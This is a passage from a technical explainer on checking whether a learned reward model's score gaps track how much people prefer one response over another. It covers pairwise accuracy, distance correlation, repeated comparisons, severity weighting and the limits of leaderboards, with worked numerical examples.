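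The difference can be large. Suppose μ is 5, helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2, and one response in a group of eight breaks the rule. If training computes r − 5c before normalizing, the penalty for the violation equals 5 units of helpfulness, as the developer intended. If it normalizes r and c first, the penalty equals 5 × 2/0.33, or about 30 units. With four violations in the group, it equals 20. This does little harm when μ adjusts automatically until the policy meets a limit, but a developer who chose 5 deliberately would be training with a different penalty for almost every prompt.

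## Checking whether a learned reward tracks magnitude

A developer who trains a reward model on comparison labels, grades or amounts of money still has to check whether the differences between its scores match how much better people think one response is than another. The test she is most likely to run can't measure this.

### What pair accuracy misses

Razin and colleagues note that researchers evaluate reward models mainly by *accuracy*, the share of response pairs that a model puts in the same order as the true reward. In practice, people's labels on held-out pairs stand in for the true reward. The model r gets a pair right if

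$$\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)-r_{\text{true}}(x,y')\big).$$

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each learned gap, which shows which response the reward model scores higher. In the earlier example, the true gaps were 5 on a medical prompt and 0.2 on a style prompt. A reward model that learned a gap of 2 on both has an accuracy of 100%, and so does one that learned 0.001 on the medical prompt and 1,000 on the style prompt. Any change to the rewards that keeps the order of responses to each prompt leaves accuracy the same, so accuracy can't detect gaps of the wrong size.

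Reward models that predict preferences with similar accuracy can train policies of different quality. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), two versions of a reward model had about the same accuracy, but the larger one gave notably better results in reinforcement learning. The sizes of the gaps between its rewards may explain this, or it may simply have ranked the policy's own responses better. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's responses differ from those in the benchmark. Testing on the policy's own responses solves that problem, but it still checks only whether the model puts responses in the right order.

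### Correlating the gaps

Kaufmann and colleagues, who developed ResponseRank, also propose a measure of size alone, the *Pearson distance correlation*. If u is the true utility, û the predicted one, and X and X′ are two items drawn independently from the data, it is

$$\rho=\mathrm{Corr}\big(\,|u(X)-u(X')|,\;|\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\,\big).$$

The measure is 1 if the predicted gaps are proportional to the true ones, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose three responses have true utilities of 0, 1 and 10, and a model predicts 0, 1 and 2.

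| Pair | True gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Worst and middle | 1 | 1 |
| Middle and best | 9 | 1 |
| Worst and best | 10 | 2 |

The model ranks all three pairs correctly. The true gaps average 20/3 and the predicted gaps 4/3. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 10/3, and the squared deviations add up to 146/3 and 2/3. The correlation is therefore

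$$\frac{10/3}{\sqrt{(146/3)(2/3)}}=\frac{10}{\sqrt{292}}\approx 0.59.$$

Shifting all the predictions by the same amount or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the result. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast this with calibration error, which measures how far predicted choice probabilities are from the true ones. Doubling every reward changes the predicted probabilities but not the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards.

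The correlation does not measure direction. Predictions of 0, −1 and −10 would rank every pair in the example wrongly and still give a correlation of 1, so a developer also needs to measure accuracy.

A model can also get a positive score from order alone, because a gap that contains another gap must be the larger one. A score significantly above zero is therefore weaker evidence that a model has learned something about magnitude than Kaufmann and colleagues take it to be. If true utilities follow a normal distribution, a model that replaces each utility with its rank scores 0.94. If they follow an exponential distribution, where a few items are far better than the rest, it scores 0.71. A developer can compute the correlation again with the model's predictions replaced by their ranks. If the score doesn't fall, the test gives no evidence that the model's spacing adds anything to its order.

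In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, the correlation added little information beyond accuracy. With error-free choices, the Bradley–Terry model that scored 0.53 was 77.7% accurate. ResponseRank, trained on 60% of the data, scored 0.54 and was 77.5% accurate. However, the simulated annotators were equally consistent on every kind of item. The two measures should differ more when people judge one kind of prompt carelessly, or when everyone notices both typos and dangerous errors.

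### What to use as the true utilities

Real datasets don't contain true utilities, so Kaufmann and colleagues suggest fitting a Bradley–Terry model to a whole large dataset, treating its scores as the true utilities, and using them to evaluate models trained on smaller parts of the data. This shows how much a method can learn from limited data, but it can't test the Bradley–Terry assumption. If careless judgements made a drug question look unimportant in the full dataset, a model that repeats the mistake still gets a high score.

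Stated amounts of money are a more independent stand-in for the true gaps between responses, but errors in them lower the correlation even for a perfect model. If labelers state amounts for the same pairs twice and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.5, a model whose reward gaps matched the true gaps should correlate with either set at only about √0.5, or 0.71.

Whether the correlation reveals wrong weights between prompts depends on how the developer computes it. Suppose three responses to a medical prompt have utilities of 0, 50 and 100, three responses to a style prompt have utilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the reward model predicts 0, 1 and 2 for both sets. The correlation within each prompt is 1 because the predicted spacing is right, so averaging the two correlations would hide the error. If the developer instead pools the six gaps between responses to the same prompt, three from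 each prompt, the correlation is 0.32, which reveals the error.

Pooling gaps across prompts works only if the true gaps are on the same scale for every prompt. Amounts of money meet this condition, but scores fitted to comparison labels may not. The developer should also leave out gaps between responses to different prompts, which the original definition includes, because adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes those gaps without changing which policy is best.

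### Repeating the same comparison

A Bradley–Terry reward model predicts how often people will choose each response, and a developer can test these predictions by showing the same pairs to many people. For example, she could ask 25 people about each of 40 medical pairs for which the model predicts that the better response wins about 90% of the time. If the pairs are alike, the 1,000 answers give the true frequency to within about two percentage points.

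Suppose the model predicts that the better response in the medical pairs will win 90% of the time, but it wins only 75%. A 90% win rate implies a reward gap of 2.2, and 75% implies 1.1, so the model's gaps on these pairs are twice as large as the choices support. If the style pairs show the same factor, only the overall scale is wrong, and changing the KL penalty λ can correct it. If the style pairs match their predictions, the model has overstated medical gaps relative to style gaps.

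Passing this test shows that the model predicts which response annotators choose, but not that it predicts how strongly they prefer it. In the earlier example about a drug interaction, careless annotators chose the better answer only 65% of the time, although the gap in quality was large. A reward model that predicts 65% passes the test but underestimates that gap.

### Refitting with different noise

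Reward gaps inferred from choices depend on the assumed noise, so a developer can refit the model with different noise and see whether her decision changes. Suppose she must choose between one improvement that wins 99.9% of the time and two improvements on other prompts that each win 95% of the time. With logistic noise, the single improvement is worth 6.9 and the pair 5.9, so she picks the single improvement. With normal noise on the scale used earlier, the single improvement is worth 5.0 and the pair 5.3, so she picks the pair. The labels don't justify either choice, because at these win rates they barely distinguish the two kinds of noise.

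In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind on Chatbot Arena votes. The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model one score, so two models' results against shared opponents predict how often one should beat the other. They compared these predictions with the head-to-head votes. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 non-tied votes, whereas their results against other models predicted 60.3%.

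Across 1.8 million votes, win rates between related models were consistently further from 50% than their scores predicted. The log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as predicted, which turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. Between different sizes of one model generation, they were 1.26 times as large. Choice theorists expected this pattern because near-copies share most of their qualities, so people compare them on the few details that differ. A newer, smaller set of votes showed the same pattern, though less conclusively.

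Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the problem matters mostly to developers who want to know how far a new version leads the old one, not just which model ranks higher. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that reward models have the same fault. This is plausible because many training pairs consist of two similar responses from one policy. A developer could test it by fitting a separate choice consistency β to those pairs.

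She can also vary β by kind of prompt. The labels don't determine the right values, but she can find out how much the values would have to differ to change her decision. If halving β on medical prompts would change it, she needs other evidence, but if it would take a fiftyfold reduction, she can be fairly confident in her decision.

### Weighting errors by severity

Suppose two reward models each rank 90 of 100 pairs correctly. The first gets ten style pairs wrong, each with a weight of 0.2. The second gets nine of these style pairs wrong, along with one dangerous medical pair that has a weight of 100. The weighted errors total 2 for the first model and 101.8 for the second. Weighted accuracy, which Whitfill and Slocum also used to evaluate CDPO, therefore distinguishes the two models.

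Pairwise accuracy uses only the sign of each predicted reward gap, so a model that ranks every pair correctly gets a perfect score even if the sizes of its gaps are wrong. Wrong gaps may make the trained policy give dangerous answers more often, so a developer should also check the policy's own responses and weight the errors by severity.

Several recent benchmarks score the severity of errors. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored 21 open-weight models' answers to 10,000 questions from 0 to 4 for severity. Models with the same error rate often differed in how quickly errors became rarer as severity rose, and the error rate left 64.5% of the variation in this measure unexplained. Some of that unexplained variation may be estimation error, but an error count can't distinguish a wrong date from an invented court ruling, to use Wang's example.

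The weights remain a choice. *HALF* (2025), a fairness evaluation, gives domains where mistakes have severe consequences three times the weight of domains where the consequences are mild. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. A model that makes one severe error scores better than a model that makes ten mild ones if the ratio is 3 to 1, but worse if it is 24 to 1. The medical researchers chose their weights from a grid of candidates because these weights kept the ranking of models stable, which isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

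Other benchmarks use language models to judge severity. *SHARP* (2026) has three models grade the harm in each response and summarizes the grades with statistics that emphasize the worst cases. But the grades are ordinal, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 doesn't give the steps between them a known size.

A model judge can also rank errors in the same order as people but differ on how much worse one is than another. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) had people and models rate examples containing different kinds of error on a 100-point scale. In one set of results, people, GPT-4o and a model called Doubao all rated gender errors lowest, then colour errors, then type errors. People rated colour errors 21 points below type errors, while GPT-4o rated them 11 points below and Doubao 6. A developer who takes severity weights from a model should first compare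 them with people's ratings on some of the same cases.

### Asking people to choose between bundles

The most direct way to check whether a learned reward tracks magnitude is to ask people to choose between bundles of fixes on different prompts, then compare their choices with the reward totals. The reward model that learned a gap of 2 on both prompts assigns 4 to two style fixes and 2 to the medical correction, so it predicts that people would prefer the style fixes. The true gaps are 0.2 for each style fix and 5 for the correction, so people would prefer the correction unless they were offered more than 25 style fixes. A few choices with different numbers of style fixes would reveal the error.

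Comparing two bundles is most informative when the reward totals favour one and a simple count of wins favours the other. If both favour the same bundle, a model that captures only order makes the same prediction as one that captures magnitude. The developer should answer some of the questions herself, because her annotators may have different priorities. If choices often contradict the totals in no consistent direction, the value of one fix may depend on which other fixes are in the bundle.

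### What leaderboards leave out

The same question applies to whole models on public leaderboards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors to Chatbot Arena vote by pressing one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. None records how much better an answer is or how much the prompt matters.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) objects that averaging win rates treats all wins equally, and presents the Bradley–Terry score as the remedy. The score accounts for the strength of a model's opponents, but a win on a medical question still counts the same as a win on a limerick. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes a second adjustment, which gives less weight to votes on pairs of models that are compared often. This adjustment also corrects only for which models were compared, so it doesn't account for what people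 asked them.

A lead of 400 points on the leaderboard's scale means odds of about 10 to 1, or about 909 wins in 1,000 votes. Suppose each win is a style improvement worth 0.2, for a total of 182. If two of the 91 losses are dangerous errors worth 100 each and the rest are worth 0.2, the losses total 218, so the model is worse overall despite its 400-point lead. Pooling voters is a separate problem, which Gölz and colleagues showed can put a model with lower average utility first. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that such evaluations reward perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrain correctness, honesty and safety.

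The voting data include each prompt's language and task category, so a developer can calculate results by category and weight each category by how much it matters to her. But within a category, she can't tell how serious each loss was without reading the responses. The data also omit voters' identities, so she can't group votes by person. Small leads are weak evidence anyway, since *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that removing very few votes can change which models rank at the top.

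| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is high, but the policy makes serious errors | Reward gaps are too small on serious cases, or training cancels them | Check the reward model's gaps on those errors: if they are large enough, the fault is in training |
| Predicted win rates are too extreme | The overall scale is wrong, or only some kinds of prompt are | Repeat comparisons and compare the error across kinds of prompt |
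| An important prompt has small gaps | Annotators found it hard to judge, or they care little about it | Ask them to choose between fixing it and fixing other prompts |
| Gaps correlate well within prompts but poorly when pooled | The reward model weights prompts wrongly, or labelers use different scales | Have all labelers value the same pairs |
| The decision changes with the noise model | There are too few labels, or the assumed noise decides it | Resample the labels with one noise model: if the decision stays the same, the assumption decides it |
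| A model leads a leaderboard but disappoints in use | Its wins are minor, or the developer's prompts are different | Compare models on her own prompts, by number of wins and by severity |
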